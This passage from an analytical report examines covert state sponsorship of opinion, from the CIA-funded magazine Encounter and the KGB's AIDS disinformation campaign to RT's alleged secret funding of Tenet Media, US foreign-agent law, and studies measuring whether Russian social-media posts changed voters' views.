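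In April 1966 the *New York Times* linked the Congress to the CIA, and several prominent supporters, including Kristol, publicly vouched for its independence. In February 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* exposed the network of foundations. That May a former CIA official, Thomas Braden, wrote that the agency had placed agents in the Congress and at *Encounter*. Stephen Spender, the British co-editor, resigned. Ugandan authorities jailed the editor of a journal linked to the Congress, and someone firebombed the home of an editor in Japan. According to the CIA history, those who had not known faced an awkward choice. If they said they had suspected something, people would ask why they had not investigated, and if they said they had noticed nothing, they would look naive. Their later accounts are therefore weak evidence of what they had believed.

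The exposure also comes close to one of the tests that separate the theories, because an audience learned who had paid for a message it liked. The results were mixed. The Congress never recovered its standing, but it also lost Josselson and changed its name and managers, so distrust may not have been the only cause. *Encounter* lasted until 1991. In *The Cultural Cold War*, a review of Saunders's book for a CIA journal, Troy (2002) notes that Saunders names nobody who changed sides politically after the revelations. That is roughly what Williams's theory predicts for people who wanted the arguments anyway. It is also what honest anti-communists would have done, since their objections to the Soviet Union didn't depend on who funded the magazine.

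### Whether the payer called the tune

Saunders argues that the money influenced what *Encounter* published. The editors could print whatever they liked as long as it didn't harm American interests. She quotes an official of the Congress who scolded them for accepting a piece critical of American policy in China and reminded them that the Paris office was to see controversial articles first. The magazine examined repression in communist countries closely but published little criticism of Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist campaign. The philosopher Richard Wollheim told her that the magazine appeared to offer the whole range of opinion but always stopped short at certain areas of American foreign policy.

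The historian Hugh Wilford puts more weight on what the recipients wanted. *The CIA, the British Left and the Cold War*, Ramsay's review of Wilford's 2003 book, quotes Wilford's conclusion that CIA operations affected every section of the British left. But Wilford denies that those involved were "dupes or slaves of American foreign policy". He thinks anyone who calls them that repeats the mistake of the Labour leader Hugh Gaitskell, who took all critics of his defence policy for Kremlin puppets. In a later book, Wilford wrote that Americans in the CIA's client groups first followed the agency's instructions and then improvised. Warner (2007), in *The Mighty Wurlitzer*, a review of that book, agrees that such partners nearly always serve both the agency's agenda and their own.

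Troy argues against Saunders that *Encounter* published about 2,000 articles and reviews while the CIA supported it, and he finds only two doubtful cases in her book where the agency may have kept something out. *Encounter* did turn down Dwight Macdonald's "America! America!", an essay hostile to his own country. Josselson certainly pressed the editors to drop it, though he may have done so to protect his plans for getting the Congress away from CIA money.

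A count of vetoes can't show whether a magazine was independent, however, because a sponsor who chooses the right editor rarely needs them. O'Brien's *Some Encounters with the Culturally Free* made this point about *Encounter* soon after its exposure. Dissent doesn't prove independence either. In 1953 the Paris office asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom an American court had sentenced to death for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. Josselson thought that such appeals did the Congress no harm and improved its reputation for integrity among the people it wanted to reach.

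The American branch of the Congress provides better evidence, because it disobeyed. The CIA wanted the branch to keep quiet about McCarthy, but in 1954 the branch helped publish a book that compared his methods with those of totalitarians. Its members also quarrelled with Josselson over tactics. One of them, Arnold Beichman, recalled that he had no objection to what Josselson was doing, "but he wasn't going to do it in my name". Josselson and his superior in Washington decided that the branch had become too controversial, the money stopped, and the branch suspended its activities in January 1957. This supports Wilford, since the recipients did as they pleased, and Saunders, since the groups that survived were the ones that suited the sponsor.

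The two historians disagree less about the facts than about what counts as control. The CIA seems to have made few people write things they didn't believe, but it decided which of the many sincere anti-communists would have a well-funded magazine, and readers couldn't take this into account because they didn't know about it. Comparing *Encounter* with magazines whose editors held similar views but had no CIA money would show more clearly how much the money changed. Laqueur suspected that ordinary foundations would have allowed the Congress less freedom than the CIA did.

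### Jakob Segal and the AIDS story

Unlike *Encounter*, which gave its readers opinions they could argue with, the Soviet security service, the KGB, spread a plainly false claim about AIDS. On 17 July 1983 the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, a known KGB outlet, printed a letter from an unnamed "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The writer claimed that the Pentagon had created the disease in experiments at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, and that similar research in Pakistan could bring it to India. According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), the letter did not have the desired effect, and two years passed before the next attempt.

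The Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*, by the historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, includes documents from the Bulgarian state archives about the Soviet campaign to blame AIDS on the United States. In a telegram of 7 September 1985, the KGB told its Bulgarian counterpart that it wanted people abroad to believe AIDS came from an American weapons experiment that had got out of control. It cited reports in the Indian press as evidence, though the letter making this claim had appeared in *Patriot*, the KGB's own outlet in India. That October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published the story.

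The campaign still lacked a named scientist. In September 1986 the Stasi, East Germany's security service, promised the Bulgarians a "scientific study" that would prove AIDS was an American weapon. The study, by the East Berlin biophysicist Jakob Segal and his wife Lilli, had just circulated in a brochure at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare, Zimbabwe. In a 1987 telegram the KGB told the Bulgarians that Segal's publications had become well known and had drawn a strong response in Africa. In *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation*, Bailey (1987), a US State Department official, counted more than 50 countries where major newspapers had carried the story. Her department had an interest in making the campaign look serious, and the KGB had an interest in making it look successful. Neither measured how many readers believed the story.

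Historians still can't say how far the Stasi directed Segal. He always said publicly that he began his research on his own initiative in the summer of 1985, but a senior Stasi officer, Wolfgang Mutz, told the Bulgarians in 1986 that his service had somehow drawn Segal to the subject. Mutz may have been taking credit for a lucky find. Stasi officers gave Segal at least one piece of advice about the study before it went to Harare, though nobody knows whether he took it. By the summer of 1986 they had also registered him, his wife or both as "contact persons" under the code name "Diagnosis". A contact person didn't have to know that he was dealing with the Stasi, but Selvage and Nehring think Segal probably knew or could have guessed, because he had dealt with both the Stasi and the KGB before. About 90 per cent of the files of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch disappeared in 1989–90,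 including the dossier on this operation.

Segal could have been useful to the KGB even if it never directed him. Newspaper readers who saw a professor's name on a study had little reason to ask who had copied and distributed it, and few could have checked his virology. Russian intelligence admitted the KGB's role in 1992, but the French edition of Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, was still citing his thesis in 2018.

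Careful people also copied a smaller mistake from a plausible source. Journalists, a documentary film and thousands of web pages call the campaign "Operation Infektion", but Selvage and Nehring found only the name "Denver" in the files. "Infektion" came from a former Stasi officer whose office was not directly involved. Many of the people who repeated the wrong name were trying to expose disinformation.

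### How the methods get past careful people

In all three campaigns the sponsors offered educated people something they valued and got round the checks such people would normally make. A sceptic might want to see for himself, so the Soviet hosts staged what he would see. He might ask who was paying, so the CIA gave its journal a rich and respectable patron. If he looked for a qualified author, the brochure in Harare had one. Flattery and access work a little differently, by making a person less willing to ask questions. A guest who has enjoyed his hosts' attention may feel ungrateful if he questions them, or fear that he won't meet the leader next time. The critic Edward Said, reviewing Saunders's book *Who Paid the Piper?* in the *London Review of Books*, complained that few major intellectuals had resisted the CIA's "cushy foreign jaunts" and secret subsidies.

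The money and flattery also went mostly to people who already agreed. The Webbs wanted a planned society before they went to Moscow, and Kristol was an anti-communist before anyone funded him. This fits Mercier's view that propaganda seldom converts anyone. It fits almost as well with the explanation that officials chose sympathetic people because they were easier to work with, in which case the files would contain few conversions even if conversion were possible. Officials would have found it harder to select readers in fifty countries this way, but the documents contain very little about those readers.

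### Why archives make intellectuals look gullible

Cases like these have given intellectuals a reputation for being easy to fool, but they can't show whether intellectuals are fooled more often than other people. Suppose a campaign reaches 100 intellectuals and 100 others and fools 20 in each group. Intellectuals write books, letters and memoirs that libraries keep, so the archives contain evidence of all 20 fooled intellectuals but only two of the others.

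| | Reached | Fooled | Preserved in archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectuals | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Others | 100 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose a campaign reaches equal numbers of intellectuals and other people and fools 20 in each group. If records survive for all the deceived intellectuals but only a tenth of the others, a historian will find 20 cases against two, although the groups were equally easy to fool. When a campaign reaches equal numbers of each, the ratio in the archive is the true ratio of the rates multiplied by the ratio of the shares preserved, here 1 × (1.0 ÷ 0.1) = 10. The error can even reverse the answer. If the campaign had fooled only 10 of the intellectuals, half the rate of the others, the archive would hold 10 cases against two, and the intellectuals would look five times as gullible. To correct for this, the historian would need to know what share of each group's cases survived,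 which can't be learned from the archive alone.

The surviving records surely tell us more about intellectuals than about ordinary readers. Boston University keeps the papers of *Encounter*, and the Hoover Institution keeps letters by leading members of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, but no library collected the thoughts of, say, a bus driver who read that the Pentagon had made AIDS. Official files are also incomplete. Most of the Stasi's files have vanished, and Laamanen (2016) notes in *VOKS Cultural Diplomacy and the Shadow of the Lubianka* that the surviving VOKS files are fragmentary.

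Sponsors add a second distortion by approaching some groups more than others. VOKS invited writers because they were influential, so intellectuals had more chances to be fooled than factory workers did. Even if both groups were fooled at the same rate per invitation, a larger share of intellectuals would have been deceived.

Historians introduce another selection bias when they decide which cases to collect. Hollander began his study because he had come to distrust intellectuals' political opinions, according to Kirkus Reviews, and a book about admirers gives less space to visitors who came home unimpressed, such as Russell, who visited Soviet Russia in 1920 and wrote a critical book about it. Ellul's claim that intellectuals are the most vulnerable to propaganda may partly reflect a similar bias, since the deceived people he could most easily have read about were those who wrote.

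## How online commentators are secretly sponsored

The officials who paid for *Encounter* chose writers who already held useful opinions and told most of them nothing about the money. American prosecutors say that RT did much the same in 2023 with political commentators on YouTube. Their evidence consists of emails, chat messages, search histories and bank records, so it shows what each person knew at the time much more clearly than the CIA's or the Stasi's files do.

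The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* (2024), made public that September, charges two Russian employees of RT, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva. It calls the company that RT allegedly paid "U.S. Company-1", but journalists quickly recognised it as Tenet Media, which the conservative commentator Lauren Chen and her husband, Liam Donovan, had founded in 2022. Tenet published videos by six right-wing commentators. No court has tested the charges, so this whole account of the scheme is the prosecutors' allegation.

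### An investor who did not exist

RT stopped broadcasting in the United States in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and distributors dropped the channel. Tenet's founders already knew the broadcaster well. One of them had billed RT's parent organisation for about 217 videos in 2021 and early 2022, and had posted about 209 of them on personal YouTube channels without mentioning RT. A producer who worked with the founders said that many guests agreed to an interview, then backed out when they heard it was for RT, and that the solution was to stop telling guests.

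In December 2022 one founder began working for a supposed investor called "Eduard Grigoriann" and three people who claimed to represent him. One of the representatives soon asked for a personality to be the face of a new YouTube channel and offered to pay that person $1 million to $2 million a year. The founder would get $8,000 a month and a share of any deal. In February the representatives sent a shortlist that included two commentators with 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers.

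The commentator with the larger audience wanted about $5 million a year, and the other wanted $100,000 for each weekly episode. The founder warned that it would be "very hard" to recoup the money from advertising and sponsors. Less than a week later, a representative replied that the investor would love to go ahead with both.

The first commentator's company eventually signed for $400,000 a month and a $100,000 signing bonus. In return he was to host four livestreamed videos a week, so the monthly fee came to about $23,000 a video. The second got his $100,000 a video. The founders' own contract, with a British company that had no website, raised their monthly fee to $25,000 once both commentators had signed.

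According to the prosecutors, Grigoriann and his three representatives were all the same person, and the founders knew where the money came from. In private messages they called their investors "the Russians", the name they had used for RT when they worked for it openly. One night in September 2023, when a payment was late, one founder searched Google for the time in Moscow.

### Why the checks failed

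Both commentators asked questions. The second asked Grigoriann to call his mobile phone, but a representative moved the call to WhatsApp or Zoom, where it is easier to hide a caller's location. The commentator liked the terms but wanted to know more about the company. The founder assured him that everybody would have time to get to know each other once the work began.

The first commentator was more persistent. He asked for an interview, a press release or anything else about the investor, and the representative suggested sending him the new channel's LinkedIn page. He kept asking, and in May 2023 he received a one-page CV describing an "accomplished finance professional" who had held senior posts at a multinational bank in Brussels and France. The bank's American affiliate has no record of such an employee.

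He objected to the phrase "social justice" in Grigoriann's CV, and the founder guessed that this was because liberals use it and Tenet was meant to be conservative. He seems to have been checking whether the investor shared his politics, and to have assumed that the investor existed. The founder proposed that the two men talk it over. On the day of their Zoom call in June, Grigoriann, who supposedly lived in Paris, announced an hour early that he was there. It was almost four in the afternoon in Paris and almost five in Moscow. He then searched for "time in Paris" and apologised for not syncing his calendar. People often get meeting times wrong, so it would have been odd to suspect anything.

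The commentators never saw some of the clearest warning signs. The representative misspelled his employer's surname in emails to the founder, and the warning about the fees passed only between the founder and the sponsor. The founder searched Google for Grigoriann's name in April 2023, with and without the name of the bank. Prosecutors repeated the searches in August 2024 and found no such person. Either commentator could have run the same searches, though the indictment doesn't record whether they did.

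A rough calculation shows how little the CV was worth. Suppose a commentator thinks there is one chance in ten that his investor is an invention. Real and invented investors can both produce a CV, so receiving one should leave his estimate where it was. Searching for the man is different. Say that 95 per cent of invented bankers would leave no trace online, against 10 per cent of real ones with such a career. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the banker is an invention rises to

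(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.51.

The percentages are guesses, but any reasonable ones give a similar contrast, because the sponsor controls what goes into a CV but can't easily control what a bank or a newspaper has published. Lateral reading, which people can learn, relies on the same difference.

The commentator also asked the wrong person about Grigoriann: the founder, who stood to earn a commission if the commentator signed. The founder was either another conservative commentator or that commentator's business partner, which was a strong cue to trust the answer. The commentator could have asked his own bank or a lawyer to look for Grigoriann independently.

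The size of the fees might have been a clue, since a commentator knows roughly what his videos earn. But rich people sometimes pay for political media that lose money, so a loss suggests a patron with a cause without revealing much about which country he comes from. Irving Kristol made a similar inference about *Encounter*, with better grounds, because its supposed patrons really were rich. RT's cover was much simpler than the CIA's. It was only one page long but still worked, perhaps because people who are about to earn millions of dollars have little wish to investigate.

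### What the sponsor asked for

Tenet launched in November 2023. Its founders introduced Kalashnikov to the staff as an outside editor, and he brought in Afanasyeva under the name "Helena Shudra". Neither said they worked for RT. Between January and June 2024, Afanasyeva supplied links to about 841 video clips, which the staff routinely posted on Tenet's social media channels. Tenet published nearly 2,000 videos in all, so if the staff used almost every clip, about two-fifths of its output came from RT.

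The staff sometimes objected. In February 2024 Afanasyeva sent a video of a well-known American commentator visiting a Russian grocery store, and a producer complained that it felt like "overt shilling". A founder wanted it posted, and the producer gave in. By June the founders were letting the two Russians post directly.

Afanasyeva had less control over the commentators. She complained that they rarely shared Tenet's videos with their own followers, but the founder pointed out that their contracts didn't require it. She then had the founder introduce a second invented colleague, "Victoria Pesti", who asked everyone to share the company's posts daily.

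The most explicit request came after gunmen killed about 145 people at a Moscow music venue on 22 March 2024. Afanasyeva asked for one of Tenet's creators to make a recording. Although ISIS had claimed responsibility, she suggested "the Ukraine/U.S. angle", saying the attackers had been heading for the Ukrainian border. The founder approached a third commentator and reported that he was happy to cover the attack. It is unclear from the indictment whether the commentator heard about the suggested angle or what he said on air.

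After the charges became public, three of the commentators, Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson, described themselves as victims. Pool said that he alone had controlled the content of his show. Prosecutors partly agree that the commentators were victims, alleging that RT employees and Tenet's founders worked together to deceive two of them. They concede that the views in Tenet's videos were "not uniform", but say the subjects often suited Russia's interest in widening American divisions.

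The commentators may well have said only what they already thought. If so, they would have a good defence against a charge of lying to their audiences, but the sponsor may still have got what it wanted. A sponsor that chooses people carefully may not need to give them orders, as may have happened with the editors of *Encounter*. To find out whether the money changed what the commentators said, researchers would need to compare each one's statements on, for example, aid to Ukraine before and after he signed, and then compare any change with that among similar unsponsored commentators. Even if they found no difference, RT would have paid for people with large followings to lend their names to a company that also distributed RT's clips.

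Between October 2023 and August 2024, Tenet received about 30 transfers worth $9.7 million from companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. One Turkish company sent $318,800 labelled as payment for iPhones. Tenet passed about $8.7 million on to the production companies of three commentators. According to the Justice Department's *Two RT Employees Indicted For Covertly Funding And Directing U.S. Company*, the foreign transfers made up nearly 90 per cent of everything Tenet deposited. Advertising and other income therefore can't have brought in much more than $1 million.

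Tenet's videos got more than 16 million views on YouTube for $9.7 million, or about 60 cents a view. This is an upper bound, because Tenet also posted on TikTok, Instagram, X and other platforms, for which the indictment gives no figures. If those platforms brought as many views again, the price was about 30 cents. But one fan can watch a hundred videos, and the price per viewer who changed his mind might be far higher. The average Tenet video got about 8,000 views on YouTube, which is modest for a company whose two stars had 3.7 million subscribers between them, although many people may subscribe to both.

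### How much the speakers knew

Tenet's star commentators knew that someone was paying but were wrong about who. Speakers in other campaigns have ranged from knowing much less than that to knowing everything about the sponsorship.

In the Russian operation that OpenAI described in October 2026, the Social Research Center hired researchers in Latin America who seem to have known nothing about it. They had even less reason to be suspicious than the commentators at Tenet, who had noticed that their investor was hard to find.

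Influencers, who earn money or favours from a large social media following, know who their hosts are when they accept free trips to China. In 2025 a Chinese exchange programme invited young Americans with at least 300,000 followers on a ten-day tour with all expenses paid. Such guests can truthfully say that nobody wrote their scripts, as many of the writers whom VOKS invited to Moscow could have. But the hosts choose the itinerary, and the influencers may want another invitation. Whether followers learn who paid depends mostly on the influencer. If he tells them, the sponsorship isn't covert, though they may still get a selective picture of the country.

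Israel's foreign ministry paid for a campaign with American influencers in 2025. Bridges Partners, a company that worked on the campaign, disclosed it in papers filed with the US Justice Department that September. The papers described a budget of up to $900,000 for 14 to 18 influencers and 75 to 90 posts in total. The influencers must have known that someone was paying, and they could probably guess which country would benefit. But the papers didn't name the influencers, so even a follower who found the filing couldn't tell which posts belonged to the campaign. Someone who watched one of the videos might have learned no more about its sponsor than Tenet's viewers did.

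Some American influencers have worked for their own government without telling their readers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon secretly installs military influencers in civilian roles* (2026), which reprints a *Washington Post* investigation, covers several conservative veterans with large followings. Pentagon records listed Rob Maness, a retired Air Force colonel with more than 135,000 followers on X, and Kurt Schlichter, a retired Army colonel with nearly 620,000, as civilians in the office that oversees personnel. Both men regularly praised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in articles or posts that didn't mention a government role. Maness also defended one of Hegseth's policies in a letter to the *Post*, signed as a retired officer.

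The evidence for covert sponsorship is weaker here than in the Tenet case. The reporters couldn't establish whether the Pentagon paid the men, since people in such posts can work without a salary, and they found no request for a particular article. A third veteran, Thomas Anderson, said that he had worked only on a task force on the war colleges and that no government had ever paid him for his writing. He had defended Hegseth's changes to the military before he joined, and the others may also have believed what they wrote. Readers could still reasonably want to know that a man praising the defence secretary worked in the secretary's department. The Pentagon disclosed one such appointment, that of the journalist Jerry Dunleavy, which suggests that it could have disclosed the others.

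The people at the far end know everything because they invented the commentators, as the Iranian operators of the "Bogus Bylines" did. The US military has done something similar. In 2022, researchers exposed fake accounts that had spread American messages in the Middle East and Central Asia, along with wild rumours, such as one that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, notes that some accounts linked to websites whose footers named US Central Command as the sponsor. Hardly anybody engaged with the accounts. The Pentagon then ordered a review of its clandestine psychological operations.

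| Who delivered the message | What they knew about the sponsor | What the audience could learn at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the Russian-run Social Research Center | Apparently nothing | Nothing |
| Tenet's two star commentators (alleged) | That a rich investor was paying, but not that he was an invention of RT | Nothing about the funding |
| Guests on paid trips to China | Who their hosts were | Whatever the guest chose to say |
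| Influencers in Israel's campaign | That someone was paying, and probably for which country | A public filing that didn't name them |
| Veterans with undisclosed Pentagon roles | Their own position | Nothing, until reporters found the records |
| Tenet's founders (alleged) | That "the Russians" were paying | Nothing |
| Operators of the Iranian "journalists" and the US military's fake accounts | Everything | Nothing about the Iranians; sometimes a footer naming Central Command |

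How much a speaker knew affects how we judge him and how useful he is to the sponsor, but it hardly matters to the audience, which in most of these cases lacks the same information either way. An unaware speaker is sincere, but the sponsor can't give him orders without explaining where they come from, so Afanasyeva had to coax Tenet's commentators through invented colleagues and got little from them. Someone who knows the sponsor can follow instructions, but he has to lie to his audience and might one day confess. Invented journalists do exactly what their operators want, but they have no followers and have to rely on an editor's audience.

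### A market that already hides its customers

Some American campaigns already ask influencers to hide who is paying them, so a foreign state that wants to hire influencers doesn't have to teach them to do it. In *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) describe a complex and opaque industry behind posts that look spontaneous. Their recent American examples include creators who posted oddly similar messages supporting a Senate candidate in Kentucky. They also credit influencers with drawing people into politics, including people whom politicians have usually ignored.

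No federal rule in the United States requires influencers to disclose payments for political support on social media, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and only a few states have such a rule. Viewers can look through a candidate's campaign finance reports, but campaigns often pay through middlemen, so the reports may not name the influencer. Some creators said that campaigns had asked them to conceal the payment.

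NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how many influencers would agree to hide payments for political videos. In October 2026 it invented a consultancy called R&H Strategies and emailed 60 American political influencers. According to Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026), each could earn between $750 and $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate who suited their politics. TikTok prohibits paid political content in the United States, and the email asked the influencers not to tell viewers about the payment because the campaign wanted content that felt "organic".

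Twenty-one influencers were interested and didn't object to the condition that they hide the payment. Five refused and two asked about it. Heather Overstreet, a conservative from Missouri with 73,200 followers, told the supposed consultants that the plan was against the rules and later posted a recording of the call. NewsGuard then spoke by phone with 12 of the interested influencers or their representatives, and nine confirmed that they would hide the payment. Nobody made a video or received any money.

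The headline figure in NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), that 35 per cent "agree", is generous. The 21 of 60 influencers it counts had only replied to an email. Nine confirmed by phone, which is 15 per cent of the 60, and three of those nine were talent managers speaking for their clients. One manager later denied that the conversations amounted to accepting a deal. The true share could also be higher, because 32 of the influencers neither accepted, refused nor asked about the condition, and some of them may never have opened the email. Among the other 28, three-quarters were willing to talk. Even a perfectly random sample of 60 would leave a wide margin of error, from about 24 to 48 per cent.

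The test concerned domestic politics, and NewsGuard matched the candidates to the influencers' views, so the results don't show how many would have worked for a foreign government or a cause they disliked. NewsGuard, as quoted by Political Wire, wanted to know how readily influencers would pass off paid campaign messaging "as their own work". But a foreign sponsor would hide its identity behind an agreeable offer from a private firm, as Grigoriann did, and an influencer who accepts without finding out who is behind the offer can't tell a foreign sponsor from a domestic one. NewsGuard's firm, like RT's investor, was fictional, so a more informative version of the test would record how many people tried to verify that the firm existed.

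RT allegedly paid Tenet's second commentator at least 50 times as much for one video as NewsGuard offered. Tenet's videos were longer and its stars much more famous, but the comparison suggests that a sponsor willing to use less famous speakers could hire many of them for the same money.

### The law on foreign agents

American law is stricter when the hidden customer is foreign. Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda before the Second World War, hoping that the "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter it, according to *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* on FARA.us, a website run by an American law firm. The Act requires people to register with the Justice Department if they do political work, publicity or certain other jobs in the United States for a "foreign principal", which can be a foreign government, political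 party, company or private individual. Some agents are exempt. The Act doesn't forbid anybody to work for a foreign government or to spread its views.

Those who register must state whom they work for, what they do and how much they earn, and anyone can read their answers online. They must also state conspicuously on the material they distribute whom they are distributing it for. Anyone who wilfully fails to register can go to prison for up to five years. Prosecutors can also use a separate law, Section 951, against people who act for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. Violations carry up to ten years in prison, and the law has no register of its own.

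If Tenet had registered, its videos would have carried a notice about RT. But the Act relies on agents to come forward, and those who know most about a secret sponsor usually have the most to lose by disclosing it. The Act also does little when commentators have been deceived, because people can't wilfully hide what they don't know. A sponsor that keeps its commentators ignorant therefore gets sincere speakers, protects them from prosecution, and has fewer potential witnesses against it. The Act also doesn't apply when an American department hides its links with American influencers, because no foreign principal is involved.

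The Justice Department enforced the Act more actively after 2016. But a memo from Attorney General Pam Bondi on 5 February 2025 limited criminal charges under both laws to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage" by foreign governments, according to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. The department's registration unit was to focus on civil cases, new rules and advice. The memo also closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The closure's stated aims, as the law firm Saul Ewing (2026) quotes them, were to free resources and end the risk of "further weaponization" and abuse of prosecutors' discretion.

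The cut is partly defensible, because a law that covers any foreign company or individual gives prosecutors wide discretion over whom to pursue, and the Department once applied it to accurate Canadian films about acid rain. But covert sponsorship of commentators involves no stolen secrets, so it doesn't look much like traditional espionage. Unless prosecutors decide that false names and shell companies make it similar enough, the memo seems to rule out criminal charges for a new scheme like Tenet. A civil suit can make a known agent register, but investigators first have to discover the agent, and the Tenet evidence came from a criminal investigation with access to private messages and bank accounts.

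The policy changed again in September 2025, when President Trump issued a memorandum that made it a priority to enforce the Act against non-governmental organisations and Americans abroad or with close foreign ties, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update*. Together, the two memos would make charges less likely for covert state publicity and scrutiny more likely for advocacy groups, which invites the suspicion of selective enforcement that Bondi said she wanted to end. Individual cases have had different outcomes. By June 2026 FARA.us had reported that a jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman from Florida, of violating the Act. Later that year it reported that the Department had deferred its prosecution of Sue Mi Terry, a foreign policy expert accused of working secretly for South Korea.

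On 16 September 2026 the Department of Justice publicly reminded people of the penalties for unregistered foreign agents, and named covert funding and false affiliations among the practices the law is meant to stop. The law firm Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), thought more cases might follow after a fairly quiet year.

YouTube deleted Tenet's channel soon after the charges became public, and the company closed within days, but the prosecution has made little progress. Kalashnikov and Afanasyeva were at large when the Justice Department announced the case, and both apparently worked from Moscow. The indictment doesn't charge the founders or any of the commentators. American federal courts don't normally try people who have never appeared before them, so no jury will hear the evidence about Grigoriann as long as the two Russians stay away.

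## Field measurements: whom campaigns reached and whether opinions moved

The 16 million YouTube views of Tenet's videos measure reach, or how often people came across a message. A message's effect is the difference between what people think after seeing it and what they would have thought otherwise. Nobody can observe what they would have thought, so researchers estimate it from similar people whom the campaign missed.

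Even reach is hard to measure. Twitter told US senators in 2017 that users had viewed posts by the Internet Research Agency 288 million times in ten weeks around the 2016 presidential election. The agency, which has close links to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. The number of people reached was much smaller, because one person can view hundreds of posts. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, estimated it at about 32 million. They multiplied the roughly 51 million American adults on Twitter by 63 per cent, the share of their sample who had at least one Russian post in their feeds during the eight months before the vote.

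### Russian posts on Twitter

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. With the users' permission, the researchers collected everything that the accounts those users followed had posted over those eight months, about 1.2 billion posts, and looked for accounts that Twitter had identified as part of foreign campaigns.

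The researchers found 786,634 posts from foreign campaigns, 86 per cent of them Russian. One per cent of the sample, about 15 people, received 70 per cent of the Russian posts, or more than 30,000 each. Ten per cent of the sample received 98 per cent, and everyone else received about ten each on average. In the last month of the campaign the average user received four Russian posts a day, but the median user received none. The average user also received 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians.

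By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of exposure to the Russian accounts' posts came through retweets by ordinary users, not from following the accounts. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mainly reached voters who already favoured Donald Trump.

Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers in April with the same person's answers before the election. The questions covered eight policy issues, such as the border wall with Mexico, and how far apart the two candidates seemed. People who had received more Russian posts didn't move towards Trump's positions or see the candidates as further apart. The estimated relationships were around 0.05 standard deviations, a shift that would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. Because a small study can miss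 a real effect, the researchers also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could exclude anything above 0.2 standard deviations.

They found no sign of changed votes either. They estimated that Trump's support changed by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to +0.78. Only about 21 per cent of adults used Twitter. If 0.78 per cent of those users had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, and each switch moved the margin by two votes, the margin among all voters would have shifted by 0.78 × 2 × 0.21, or about 0.33 points. That is less than Trump's narrowest winning margin, which was 0.77 points in Wisconsin. The comparison assumes that Twitter users in Wisconsin were like those elsewhere and as likely to vote as other people.

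The researchers knew what was in a person's feed, but not what the person read. They studied only Twitter, and left out the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails. Exposure wasn't random, though the most obvious bias should have made the posts look persuasive even if they weren't, because someone who was drifting towards Trump would probably have followed more accounts that retweeted Russian posts. The bigger problem is that a strong Republican who already planned to vote for Trump couldn't switch to him, so the study is much weaker evidence of how undecided voters would have reacted to thousands of posts.

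Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, looked at people who had more contact with the accounts, through liking or retweeting their posts, following them, or having a friend who mentioned them. The researchers surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October 2017 and again in November. Nineteen per cent had interacted with a Russian account at some point. The main analysis compared 44 people who did so for the first time between the two surveys with 1,106 who never had.

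The researchers measured how people felt about the other party, whether they would mind having its members as relatives or colleagues, how many political accounts they followed, and how one-sided those accounts were. They also used two measures of how liberal or conservative people were. None of the six measures changed noticeably among the 44 people. On average, Russian accounts made up 0.1 per cent of people's likes, mentions and retweets.

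However, with only 44 people in one group, the standard error of a simple comparison is √(1/44 + 1/1106), or about 0.15 standard deviations. A study usually has a good chance of detecting only effects at least about 2.8 times its standard error, so Bail and colleagues would probably have missed any effect below about 0.4 standard deviations, which is large for political persuasion. They also ran a longer comparison, from early 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people who had interacted with the accounts. The larger group halved the smallest effect they could expect to detect, and they still found none, but the only question available for the whole period was a five-point scale of political ideology.

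*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* argues that the people who came across the Russian accounts were unusual to begin with, which distorts estimates of the accounts' impact. It also cites a working paper that reports a correlation between contact from the agency's automated accounts and later changes in how often, and in what tone, Twitter users tweeted.

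### Russian television in Ukraine

Ukrainians who watched Russian television in 2014 voted differently from those who didn't, but they had probably chosen those channels because they already liked Russia. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) therefore compared places that could receive Russian channels with places that couldn't. Russian analogue signals crossed the border into Ukraine, but hills and other terrain blocked them in some settlements and not in others nearby. People hadn't chosen where to live for the television reception, so if neighbouring settlements were otherwise alike, a difference in how they voted would come from the broadcasts.

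In this natural experiment, terrain determined roughly at random which villages received the signal. The comparison is valid only if terrain affected votes through television alone. If the hills that blocked the signal also cut villages off from trade or family visits across the border, researchers would mistake the effects of isolation for those of television. Comparing close neighbours makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

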